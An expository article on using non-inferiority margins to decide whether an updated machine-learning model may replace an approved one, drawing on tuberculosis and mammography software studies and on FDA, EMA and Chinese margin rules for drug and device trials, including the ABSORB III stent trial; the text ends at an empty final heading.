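# Non-inferiority margins for deciding whether an updated machine-learning model is no worse than the approved one

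## What a non-inferiority test asks of an updated model

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test of whether something new is at most slightly worse than what it would replace. The method comes from clinical trials, where a cheaper drug may be worth having even if it works no better than the existing one. The same test can be used to decide whether an updated machine-learning model (the candidate model) may replace the approved or deployed one (the reference model). The candidate may replace the reference if the test data make it implausible that performance has dropped by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The people running the test must choose this margin before they see the data.

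A hospital might use approved software to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The software gives each image an abnormality score, and people who score above a cut-off go on to a laboratory test. The maker may then offer a retrained version. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of update in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. They ran an older and a newer version of INSIGHT CXR, a product that the World Health Organization recommends for tuberculosis screening, on X-rays of 2,708 people from Ho Chi Minh City. Laboratory tests had found tuberculosis in 280 of them.

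### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

With a cut-off of 0.217, the older version flagged 253 of the 280 people with tuberculosis, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases flagged, was 90.4%. It left 1,113 of the 2,428 people without tuberculosis unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases left unflagged, was 45.8%. Specificity was low partly because a radiologist had already judged most of these people's X-rays abnormal. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the software then flags more people both with and without tuberculosis.

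The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for a single model by plotting sensitivity against the share of non-cases flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The newer version had a higher AUC, 0.78 against 0.76, but it also gave higher scores to almost everybody. At the old cut-off of 0.217, its sensitivity was 96.4% and its specificity only 23.1%, and a clinic that kept this cut-off would have sent 36.4% more people for laboratory testing. When Codlin and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.480, sensitivity returned to 90.4% and specificity rose to 43.2%, slightly below its original level. Most of the gain in AUC came from the part of the curve between 25% and 75% sensitivity,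 where screening programmes do not normally operate. The verdict on an update therefore depends a good deal on the endpoint, the quantity used to compare the two models. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, an earlier study of two rival products, also found that the same cut-off can behave differently after an update, and recommends evaluating new versions as if they were new products.

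These figures come from a sample, and another 2,708 people would have given somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the older version's sensitivity, which was estimated from only 280 cases, the interval ran from 86.3% to 93.6%.

### Why not simply require the candidate to be better?

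The obvious safeguard is a superiority test, which the candidate passes only if the data show that it outperforms the reference model. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, common in production, that a new model beat the current one by at least two points before deployment.

Many updates have a purpose other than improving accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) lists some of the reasons teams replace deployed models: to retrain on fresh data, to quantize weights (store the model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run) and to distil large models into small ones. A quantized model that performs as well as the original meets its developers' goal. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) make the same point about candidates that are simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret, because measures of predictive performance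 don't capture these advantages.

A superiority test would block nearly all updates that are exactly as accurate as the approved model. At the usual 5% significance level, such an update passes one time in twenty, by chance, and a larger test set does not make it more likely to pass.

There is still a case for the strict rule. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) counts a tie as a failed update because replacing a running model has its own costs and risks. Its evidence comes from updates that teams would accept because the validation score rose. When the score rose by half a point or less, between 38% and 64% of the updates, depending on the collection of datasets, matched or did worse than the reference model on separate data. This is a good reason to distrust small gains when an update offers only better accuracy. It is a much weaker reason to reject a candidate that halves the running cost, because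 a tie on accuracy is then an improvement overall.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models does not show that they are alike. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, call this mistaken conclusion one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. There may be no difference worth caring about, but there could equally be one that the study was too small or too noisy to find.

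*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography model, on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian breast screening programme. AUC rose from 0.908 with the older version to 0.928 with the newer one. Among 200 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them, the older version gave its highest risk score to 90 and the newer version to 89. The paper reports no difference between the versions on these cancers.

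This is a fair description of those 200 cancers but weak evidence about the two versions, because the near-tie comes from 23 cancers rising to the top score under the newer version and 24 dropping out of it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The data are therefore consistent with the newer version being noticeably worse or noticeably better on the cancers that screening misses.

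A more extreme case is the tuberculosis study's subgroup of 54 younger women who had had the disease before. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81, which would be a serious loss if real, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.299). Only three of the women had tuberculosis, so almost no difference could have been significant.

### The hypotheses and the decision rule

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data contradict it. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, stresses that failing to reject the null hypothesis establishes nothing: "we simply do not make a claim at all". The claim one wants to show therefore has to be the alternative hypothesis. The null in a test for a difference is that the models are the same, which no amount of data can prove, whereas the null in a non-inferiority test is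 that the candidate is unacceptably worse.

For an endpoint where higher is better, let d be the candidate's true performance minus the reference model's, and let Δ be the margin, a positive number. The hypotheses are then:

- Null hypothesis: d ≤ −Δ (the candidate is worse by the margin or more)
- Alternative hypothesis: d > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin)

A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means approving a candidate whose loss is at least as large as the margin. Testers set the highest acceptable probability of this error in advance, usually at 5% or 2.5%. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, or here, of approving an acceptable candidate.

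The decision rule uses the estimated difference and its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically strays from the truth. For a 5% type I error, one subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. The result is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, and the candidate passes if that limit is above −Δ:

estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −Δ

Using 1.96 instead of 1.645 gives the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval and cuts the type I error to 2.5%. The null hypothesis covers every loss of Δ or more, but the type I error only needs to be calculated for a loss of exactly Δ, because candidates with larger losses pass less often.

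The whole two-sided interval tells more than the pass or fail. With a margin of 5 percentage points, it can fall in these positions:

| Interval for candidate minus reference (points) | Reading |
|---|---|
| +1 to +5 | Non-inferior, and also superior |
| −3 to +4 | Non-inferior; no difference shown in either direction |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, although the candidate is measurably worse |
| −7 to +6 | Inconclusive; the reference model stays |
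| −10 to −6 | Worse by more than the margin |

In the third row, a candidate can be demonstrably worse and still pass, because the margin is the loss that somebody has agreed to accept. The interval cancers would fall in the fourth row if the margin were 5 points. There are too few data to tell whether the newer mammography model is worse on those cancers by more than the margin, so under a non-inferiority rule the reference model stays in place.

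Hong and colleagues give an example of the last row. Their reference model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which classifies by pooling the trees' votes. The candidate had only 10 trees and needed less computation to run. Both recognised activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensor data. The endpoint was the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity for each activity and averages the results. The candidate scored 0.072 lower, with an interval for the difference from −0.097 to −0.047. The margin was 0.036, so the entire interval lay below −0.036.

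### Not detecting harm and showing non-inferiority

In practice, the mistake that a non-inferiority test guards against is often a cautious-sounding rule to ship the update unless the evaluation shows that it is worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a numerical example of how badly this rule can fail. The candidate is much worse than the reference model, with a true loss of 0.20 against a margin of 0.05. The estimates are normally distributed around the true value of −0.20, with a standard error of 0.10.

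Under the "no detected harm" rule, the team holds the candidate back only if even the upper confidence limit is below −0.05. The candidate goes out whenever

estimate + 1.645 × 0.10 ≥ −0.05, that is, whenever the estimate is −0.2145 or higher.

The true value is −0.20, and the threshold lies 0.0145 below it, or 0.145 standard errors. A normally distributed estimate exceeds the threshold with probability 0.558, so the bad model is released more often than not.

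Under the non-inferiority rule the lower limit has to clear the margin:

estimate − 1.645 × 0.10 ≥ −0.05, that is, the estimate must be +0.1145 or higher.

The estimate would have to overshoot the truth by 0.3145, or 3.145 standard errors. The probability of that is about 0.00083.

The table gives the probability of release for other true losses, calculated the same way with the same margin and standard error. It adds a third rule, which releases the model whenever the estimate is within the margin, regardless of uncertainty.

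| Rule | Estimate needed | True loss 0.20 | True loss 0.05 | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | −0.2145 | 0.558 | 0.95 | 0.984 |
| Estimate within the margin | −0.05 | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.691 |
| Non-inferiority | +0.1145 | 0.00083 | 0.05 | 0.126 |

The 5% refers to the middle column, where the loss exactly equals the margin. In that case, the non-inferiority rule approves the candidate 5% of the time, while the "no detected harm" rule approves it 95% of the time. The "no detected harm" rule controls only the rate of false alarms about good models.

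The "no detected harm" rule also gives a developer who wants an update released a reason to test it on as few cases as possible. If a smaller test set doubled the standard error to 0.20, the bad candidate's chance of release would rise from 0.558 to about 0.81. With a standard error of 0.05, it would drop to about 0.09. Simulations by the same authors show that the problem gets worse when the rule has to cover many subgroups at once.

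The last column shows the drawback of the stricter rule. With a standard error of 0.10, a candidate exactly as good as the reference model passes the non-inferiority test only about one time in eight. Raising that chance to 80% would require a standard error of about 0.02, and therefore roughly 25 times as much data, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. When a good update fails, the fault lies in the size of the evaluation rather than in the test.

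### What the test leaves open

The test calculation does not determine the margin, but the choice of margin can decide the result. In the random forest example, the one-sided lower limit was −0.093, so the smaller forest fails with a margin of 0.036 but passes with a margin of 0.10. Hong and colleagues say they picked 0.036 for illustration, to suit a small dataset, and that in real use the margin should come from domain knowledge and the purpose of the study.

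It is not obvious whose knowledge should set the margin for the tuberculosis software. Each point of sensitivity lost means more people whose disease goes unnoticed, and each point of specificity lost means more laboratory tests that a screening programme has to pay for. These losses affect the maker, the regulator and the hospital very unequally, and the maker has an interest in a wide margin. Drug trials partly address this by working out the whole effect that the existing drug reliably has (M1) and then deciding how much of it may be lost (M2). It is much less clear whether anything comparable exists for predictive accuracy. The margin also has to be tolerable over many updates, because if each new version only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, small permitted losses can add up to a large one, an effect known as bio-creep.

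## How the margin is derived in drug trials

Drug researchers usually run a non-inferiority trial when a placebo would be unethical, such as when doctors already have a treatment that prevents death or permanent harm. They compare the new drug with the existing one, called the active control, which has the same role as the reference model in a software update. The trial shows how the two drugs compare, but it doesn't measure whether either works better than a placebo.

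A margin chosen by intuition could therefore lead a trial to accept an ineffective drug. Suppose the control raises the recovery rate by 12 percentage points over placebo, and the investigators tolerate a loss of 15. A placebo is only 12 points worse than the control, so a large enough trial would probably find it non-inferior.

To prevent this, the margin must not exceed the control's own effect over placebo. The new trial can't supply that figure, because nobody in it takes a placebo, so it has to come from older trials. The main reference on the subject is FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration. The logic amounts to a sum:

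(new drug − control) + (control − placebo) = new drug − placebo

The new trial estimates the difference between the new drug and the existing one, and the older trials estimate the difference between the existing drug and placebo. Medical device trials use the same reasoning, but a predictive model has no obvious equivalent of the placebo trials.

### M1: the effect the control can be relied on to have

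The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method, which uses past trials of the control drug to estimate its effect before the new trial begins. The company pools the results of placebo-controlled trials in a meta-analysis, which gives an average effect with a 95% confidence interval. M1 is normally the end of that interval closest to no effect.

The agency used this method for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that was tested against an older one, streptokinase. In the pooled trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points, so the agency set M1 at 2.1 points. A value of 2.6 would have been too large if the old trials had overestimated the effect even slightly, and an M1 that is too large can get an ineffective drug approved.

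M1 also depends on which old trials go into the pool. Leaving out a trial that found no benefit makes the control look stronger and the margin wider. Six large trials compared aspirin with placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. Mortality was lower with aspirin in five of them, but in the largest, AMIS, 10.9% of the aspirin group died, compared with 9.7% of the placebo group. A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial, put the relative risk of death at 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect. FDA concluded that no margin could be set and that aspirin could not serve as the control in a non-inferiority trial on mortality.

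Some drugs, including many antibiotics, have never had a placebo trial. A margin can still be set if the gap between treated and untreated patients is very large. If 10–20% of patients recover without treatment and 70–80% recover with it, no plausible flaw in the historical records could account for the difference. If 40% recover without treatment and 55% recover with it, FDA would not accept an M1 of 15 percentage points, because a change in how doctors define the disease might explain the whole gap.

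### M2: how much of the effect may be lost

Ruling out a loss of M1 shows only that the new drug has some effect. That is a weak standard for a serious disease, because the trial left out a placebo group so that patients would not have to forgo the existing drug's benefit. The company therefore sets a smaller margin, M2, equal to the largest clinically acceptable loss. For reteplase, that was half of streptokinase's benefit, or 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

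M2 can never be larger than M1, even if the control's effect is so small that doctors would consider a loss greater than M1 unimportant. FDA is more flexible about a near miss on M2 than on M1. If a trial was meant to rule out a loss of 50% of M1 but rules out only a loss of 52%, the agency may accept the result. It would rarely accept a trial that failed to rule out a loss of M1, because the drug might then have no effect.

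Keeping half the effect is standard in trials of drugs for heart disease and stroke. In antibiotic trials, where the effects are much larger, the usual M2 is a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points. FDA acknowledges that cost is a large part of the reason for the 50% convention. If the two drugs are equally good, the number of patients required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so preserving 75% of the effect would take four times as many patients as preserving 50%.

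Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies had called M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the 2010 draft, and that the final version contained no new definition. Others argued that M2 in effect requires new drugs to be nearly as good as old ones, which US drug law does not. The FDA's answer is a 1995 policy that requires new drugs for life-threatening or contagious diseases to be as effective as the approved alternatives.

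The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft revision of its existing advice, distinguishes absolute efficacy, meaning that the drug beats a placebo, from relative efficacy, meaning that it is not unacceptably worse than the control. Preserving a fraction of the control's effect is a sensible safeguard for absolute efficacy, but EMA does not accept the fraction as a clinical justification for relative efficacy. If the control has a very large effect, patients may find losing half of it intolerable. EMA wants companies to explain what the loss would mean for patients, using evidence from other trials in the same field and advice from clinicians or patient representatives.

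The 50% rule settles little, because M2 is a value judgement, and expressing it as a percentage of M1 makes it look more like a calculation than it is. M1 does come from data, by a procedure that two statisticians could follow and largely agree on. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, found that the bodies deciding which drugs a health system should pay for give limited guidance on non-inferiority, with the exception of Germany's IQWiG.

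### An illustrative example by two methods

The figures in this example are invented. In the older trials the control beat placebo by 20 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 28. M1 is then 12, and keeping half of it gives an M2 of 6. A new trial finds the new drug 2 points worse than the control, with a standard error of 2. The lower limit is

−2 − 1.96 × 2 = −5.92

This is 0.08 points above −6, so the drug passes. Drug regulators use the stricter multiplier, 1.96 rather than 1.645. The name "95%-95% method" refers to the two intervals, one from the old trials and one from the new.

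The synthesis method uses the same data but never fixes a margin in points. The company specifies only the fraction to be preserved and then tests it in a single calculation that covers both sets of trials. To preserve half, the new drug's shortfall has to be smaller than half of the control's effect. Half of the estimated 20 points is 10, so the quantity to test is −2 + 10 = 8. The old trials' interval is 16 points wide, which implies a standard error of 16 / 3.92 = 4.08, or 2.04 for half the effect. The two sources are independent, so their squared standard errors add:

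√(2² + 2.04²) = 2.86

The test statistic is 8 / 2.86, or about 2.8. It only has to exceed 1.96, and the drug passes easily.

The difference between a narrow pass and an easy one comes from the standard error. The FDA shows that the fixed-margin method is equivalent to the same test with the two standard errors added together, which here gives 2 + 2.04 = 4.04.

| | Fixed margin | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
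| Quantity tested | 8 | 8 |
| Standard error | 4.04 | 2.86 |
| Test statistic (must exceed 1.96) | 1.98 | 2.80 |
| Worst estimate that would still pass | −2.08 | −4.40 |

The fixed-margin method uses the pessimistic end of both confidence intervals. This guards against the old trials greatly overestimating the control's effect while the new trial greatly overestimates the new drug's. Independent errors seldom combine this way. The synthesis method accounts for how unlikely that combination is, so it can pass a drug that looks 4 points worse than the control, which the fixed-margin method would reject.

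In practice the two methods often agree. Six trials had compared the blood thinner warfarin with placebo in people with an irregular heartbeat, and the pooled relative risk of stroke and similar events was 0.361, with a confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the upper limit, where warfarin's benefit is smallest, going without it multiplies the risk by 1 / 0.527, or 1.898, which was used as M1. Halving this effect on a logarithmic scale, because the measure is a ratio, gave an M2 of 1.378. The SPORTIF V trial then compared a new drug, ximelagatran, with warfarin and found a relative risk of 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper limit was above both margins, so ximelagatran failed. It also failed the synthesis test, with a statistic of −0.789 when passing required a value below −1.96.

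The choice of method changed the conclusion from one trial of the cancer pill Xeloda. The control was injected fluorouracil plus a second drug, leucovorin. Ten older trials had measured how much leucovorin added. In those trials the death rate without leucovorin was 1.264 times the rate with it, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.46, so M1 was set at the lower limit, 1.09. In the first of two new trials, the death rates on Xeloda and on the control were practically equal, but the interval for their ratio ran from 0.84 to 1.18. Because the upper limit was above 1.09, the trial failed to rule out M1. The synthesis method, applied to the same figures, gives a statistic of about −2.1, which is enough to conclude that Xeloda was better than fluorouracil alone.

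FDA accepts the synthesis method for M2 but prefers the fixed-margin method for M1, because the fixed-margin method's larger standard error leaves some room for the old evidence being out of date. This matters most when the question is whether the drug works at all. EMA is less comfortable relying on this extra room because its size depends on the standard error of the new trial, which is unknown at the planning stage. EMA therefore usually expects companies to preserve a fraction of the effect as well. It accepts the synthesis method for showing absolute efficacy if the company justifies the choice, but not for the clinical justification of a margin, because the method doesn't produce a margin in points.

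### The constancy assumption

Both methods assume that the control works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones (the constancy assumption). The new trial cannot prove this without a placebo group.

In the invented example, suppose better general care has reduced the control's benefit from 20 points to 5. A drug that does nothing is then only 5 points worse than the control, which is inside the 6-point margin. With a standard error of 2, the fixed-margin method would pass this drug about 7% of the time and the synthesis method about 38% of the time, compared with an intended error rate of 2.5%.

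Something like this may have happened with ACE inhibitors, a class of heart failure drugs. Trials repeatedly showed that they saved lives when added to the standard drugs of the time. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the standard treatment, and the FDA says it is unknown whether ACE inhibitors still have that benefit when added to these drugs.

How plausible the assumption is depends on how the effect is expressed. Death rates in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials had been falling over time. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, it saves 20 patients in 100 when 80 would otherwise die, but only 5 in 100 when 20 would. A margin of 20 points taken from the first setting would be four times the drug's whole effect in the second. The relative effect is the same in both, so FDA switched to relative risks for later clot-dissolving drugs. For tenecteplase,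 the trial had to show a relative risk of death below 1.14 against the control, and the upper limit in ASSENT II was 1.104.

The warfarin trials give some evidence that a drug's relative effect can stay similar in patients with different underlying risk. One trial, EAFT, enrolled only people who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Its placebo group had 13.3 events per 100 patient-years, against 3 to 8 in the other five trials, but its relative risk was 0.31, close to the figures in four of the five. This is reassuring about differences between patients in the early 1990s, but it doesn't show how later changes in medical care would alter the relative effect.

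FDA discourages companies from automatically halving M1 to account for these doubts. It asks them to identify the specific concern, such as a smaller effect in women when the new trial has a higher share of women, and adjust for it.

### Assay sensitivity and careless trials

A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. A superiority trial that finds a difference has demonstrated this ability. When a non-inferiority trial finds two drugs alike, both may have worked or neither may have.

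Depression is the standard example. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), the draft that preceded its current guidance, FDA estimated that about half of all placebo-controlled trials of effective antidepressants fail to distinguish the drug from placebo. If a trial finds no difference between two antidepressants, nobody can tell whether it could have detected one. The same is true of trials of drugs for pain, anxiety and insomnia. Adding a third group on placebo solves the problem where it is ethical, and EMA considers this the best design scientifically. Without a placebo group, EMA expects the company to compare the control group's results, patient mix and rate of protocol violations with those of the earlier trials.

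Careless conduct reduces a trial's assay sensitivity, its ability to detect a real difference between the drugs, and in a non-inferiority trial this favours the sponsor. Suppose a new drug is truly 8 points worse than the control, outside the 6-point margin. If 40% of the patients in both groups stop taking their pills and then have the same average outcome, the average difference shrinks to 60% of 8, or 4.8 points, and a large enough trial will find the drug non-inferior. Extra medicine taken when the assigned drug fails also shrinks the difference, because patients on the weaker drug take more of this medicine and catch up. Misclassified outcomes, the clinical counterpart of wrong labels in a test set, have a similar effect. In a superiority trial the same faults make success less likely, so the sponsor has a reason to avoid them.

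Analysts of superiority trials normally count all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they took the drug. This rule, called intention to treat, is cautious when the aim is to show a difference, but FDA warns that it can produce a false finding of non-inferiority. EMA advises against dropping patients who broke the protocol as a default instead, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. FDA mainly advises running the trial well, because adjusting for poor quality afterwards is usually impossible.

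However, EMA notes that if the new drug is better than the control, blurring the difference works against the new drug and makes the test more cautious. Since nobody knows in advance which drug is better, EMA wants the analysis planned around the less favourable possibility.

### Where the guidelines stand

FDA finalized its guidance in November 2016, but Europe's revision is still a draft. EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace a 2005 guideline on choosing the margin and a 2000 paper on switching between superiority and non-inferiority. The public consultation ran from November 2025 to 31 May 2026, and in August 2026 EMA's web page for the draft listed it as "consultation closed". EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists the revision as ongoing, without a completion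 date.

If EMA adopts the draft unchanged, it and FDA will differ on whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. FDA allows a larger M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. EMA agrees that such advantages can outweigh a modest loss of efficacy, but only in the final assessment, once the trial has demonstrated them. It does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin at the planning stage. The European rule is harder to abuse, because a sponsor can always predict fewer side effects before the trial. It also holds a drug whose main advantage is convenience to the same margin as any other.

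If a trial would need an impractical number of patients, EMA says the company should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard, rather than choose a margin to make the trial feasible.

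## How medical device trials use the same reasoning

Makers of medical devices also run non-inferiority trials with an M1 and an M2, but they usually have less evidence for deriving them. The equivalent of a placebo for an implant is a sham operation, in which the surgeon does everything except put the device in. Sham trials are rare because they expose patients to the risks of surgery without the benefit of treatment. Most new devices are therefore compared with a device already on the market, and some are tested without a comparison group.

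Blinding is also harder than in drug trials, where two pills can look identical, because a surgeon knows which implant they are using. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* (Min, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual compromise, in which the clinicians know which device each patient has but do not tell the patient. ABSORB III, a large trial of heart stents, went further. A doctor who had not implanted the device saw the patient at follow-up, and the committee that classified deaths and heart attacks did not know who had which stent, though the laboratory that reviewed images of the arteries did. Blinding matters in a non-inferiority trial because an assessor who expects two devices to perform alike can rate them as more alike than they are, which favours the new one.

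Manufacturers also revise devices often. The control in ABSORB III was a metal stent called Xience, but the trial treated six models with that name as one product. A software company that pooled several releases into a single reference model would be making the same assumption.

### The Chinese rule for high-risk devices

China puts the devices with the highest risk, including many implants, in class III. Most of them need a non-inferiority trial against a similar marketed device before they can be registered. According to Min and colleagues, who work at the centre that evaluates devices for the Chinese regulator, the margin follows the formula

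M2 = f × M1

The company estimates M1 by meta-analysis, and f is the share of M1 that may be lost. Normally f lies between 0 and 0.5. If f is 0, the margin is zero and the trial becomes a superiority trial. Setting f to 0.5 matches the FDA's convention for heart drugs.

The choice of f largely determines the size of the trial. For two equal groups, a type I error of 2.5% and 80% power, the Chinese guideline gives the number of patients per group as

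n = 7.85 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (Δ − D)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the event rates expected with the two devices, D is the expected difference between them and Δ is the margin. Suppose the control prevents failures in 9 patients out of 100, and 7% of patients are expected to have a failure with either device. With f = 0.5 the margin is 4.5 points and the trial needs about 505 patients per group. With f = 0.25 the margin is 2.25 points and it needs about 2,019. A company therefore has a strong reason to choose 0.5, and only a clinical argument about what patients would accept can push f lower.

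### Comparing a device with a fixed number

When a control group is impractical, a company can treat a single group of patients and compare the results with a fixed number, called a performance goal. The Chinese principles also allow single-group designs when a trial with a parallel control group is not possible.

Artificial joints are the best-developed case because surgeons can use them without a prior randomised trial. Instead, rating bodies in several countries compare each implant's record with a benchmark. The strictest benchmark for hip replacements is a failure rate of 5% at ten years, down from 10%. British and Dutch bodies also require at least 500 implants still under observation at ten years. Sayers, Crowther and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the sample size required to establish whether a medical device is…*, found no clear rationale for the figure of 500 and found that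 the decision did not formally account for statistical uncertainty.

They propose a one-sample non-inferiority test. The implant passes if the upper confidence limit of its failure rate is below the benchmark plus a margin δ. If the true failure rate P equals the benchmark, the number of patients needed is

n = P(1 − P) × ((1.96 + z) / δ)²

where z is 0 for 50% power and 1.282 for 90% power. With a benchmark of 5% and a margin of 3 points, 90% power requires

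0.05 × 0.95 × (3.242 / 0.03)² = 555 patients

A 1-point margin requires about 5,000 patients. The wider 3-point margin is hard to defend for an operation that works this well, because a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 8% would mean 60% more failures. Even a 1-point margin allows 20% more. If 500 patients were all followed for ten years, an implant that exactly met the benchmark would have only about an 18% chance of passing with the 1-point margin.

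In practice, many patients die before their hip implant can fail. Sayers and colleagues simulated a population in which 30% died within ten years. With the 1-point margin, 1,600 patients gave 35% power and 6,400 gave 90%. In the simulation, the method of counting failures could also change the verdict. One common method, which reports the share of all patients whose implant failed while they were alive, put the failure rate about half a point below the rate that would occur if nobody died first. That difference is half of the 1-point margin. With this method, a manufacturer could improve its record by having its implants used in older patients.

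A fixed number doesn't account for the mix of patients, which is the more serious weakness. Hip implant failure rates vary strongly with age and sex, and the usual statistical adjustments for these differences can't be made without a control group. Sayers and colleagues suggest using an established modern implant as the benchmark instead. A requirement that a diagnostic model reach, for example, 85% sensitivity has the same weakness. A model could meet it because the test cases were easy, but a reference model tested on the same cases would also score higher.

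### ABSORB III: how the company set the margin

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. Metal stents stay in the body for life, but Abbott Vascular designed Absorb, a polymer scaffold, to release a drug, support the artery and then dissolve over about three years. In the ABSORB III trial, investigators at 193 centres randomly assigned 1,322 patients to Absorb and 686 to Xience, Abbott's own drug-releasing metal stent. The endpoint was target lesion failure within a year, defined as death from heart disease, a heart attack caused by the treated artery, or a repeat procedure on the treated narrowing because of poor blood flow.

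Abbott Vascular's *Sponsor Executive Summary* (2016), written for the FDA's advisers, sets out how the margin was derived. A bare-metal stent, which releases no drug, took the place of the placebo. No trial had compared Xience with bare metal in similar patients, so the company joined two comparisons:

| Comparison | Fewer failures (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First drug-releasing stents against bare metal | 11.6 | 7.8 to 15.4 |
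| Xience against the first drug-releasing stents | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.7 |

Adding the two lower limits gave an M1 of 9 points, and keeping half of it gave a margin of 4.5 points. Abbott and the FDA agreed on this margin.

The method follows the drug guidance, with some differences. The constancy assumption has to hold for two comparisons instead of one, and the older trials counted all heart attacks, not only those caused by the treated artery. Abbott also used 90% intervals. With the 95% intervals usual for drugs, M1 would have been about 8.1 points and the margin about 4.0. But adding the lower limits of the two comparisons is conservative, so 9 points was not a generous figure by the method's standards. When Abbott instead added the two estimates and then took the lower limit, M1 was 10.1 points, and a similar calculation with 13 trials gave 10.7.

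### A margin in points when events are rarer than planned

Abbott assumed a failure rate of 7% in both groups. This was the upper confidence limit from an earlier Xience trial, whose rate was 6.1% when recalculated with ABSORB III's definition of a heart attack. On that assumption, ABSORB III would have about 96% power with 1,900 patients.

In ABSORB III, the Xience rate was again 6.1% (41 of 677 patients), and the Absorb rate was 7.8% (102 of 1,313). The FDA (2016) reported a difference of 1.71 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 3.93. The upper limit was below the 4.5-point margin, so Absorb passed.

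The margin of 4.5 points was an absolute one. A relative margin limits the ratio of the two rates instead. At the planned rate of 7%, a margin of 4.5 points allowed 64% more failures, but the same 4.5 points allows a larger proportional increase when failures are rarer:

| Failure rate with Xience | Highest Absorb rate allowed by 4.5 points | Increase this allows | Highest Absorb rate allowed by a 64% relative margin |
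|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00% (planned) | 11.50% | 64% | 11.50% |
| 6.06% (observed) | 10.56% | 74% | 9.95% |
| 3.00% (hypothetical) | 7.50% | 150% | 4.93% |

Rare events also help the new device by narrowing the confidence interval for the difference. In a trial of the planned size, a scaffold with twice Xience's failure rate would have passed about one time in three if the rates had been 3% and 6%, but almost never if they had been 7% and 14%.

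The effect in ABSORB III was modest, but Absorb's pass still depended on expressing the margin in points. The ratio of the observed failure rates is 1.28, with a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 1.82, so Absorb would have failed against a relative margin of 1.64, which is equivalent to 4.5 points at the planned rate. A trial designed around the ratio would have needed more patients, since the planned size would have given it about 80% power instead of 96%. Failing the relative margin therefore doesn't prove that Absorb was unacceptable at one year.

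Abbott also did not use earlier chest pain results to set its 4.5-point margin. Two analyses had suggested that patients with Absorb had much less chest pain, 14.5% against 23.2% in one of them, but the figures in ABSORB III were 18.3% and 18.4%. This makes EMA's refusal to accept a merely expected advantage as a reason for a wider margin look sensible.

Analysing patients by intention to treat made Absorb's results look slightly better. When the company regrouped patients by the device actually used, it did not count 70 of the 1,322 patients assigned to Absorb as having received it, most often because the doctor could not get the scaffold into place. The main analysis kept these patients in the Absorb group, although many of them had been treated with Xience.

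### What happened after the first year

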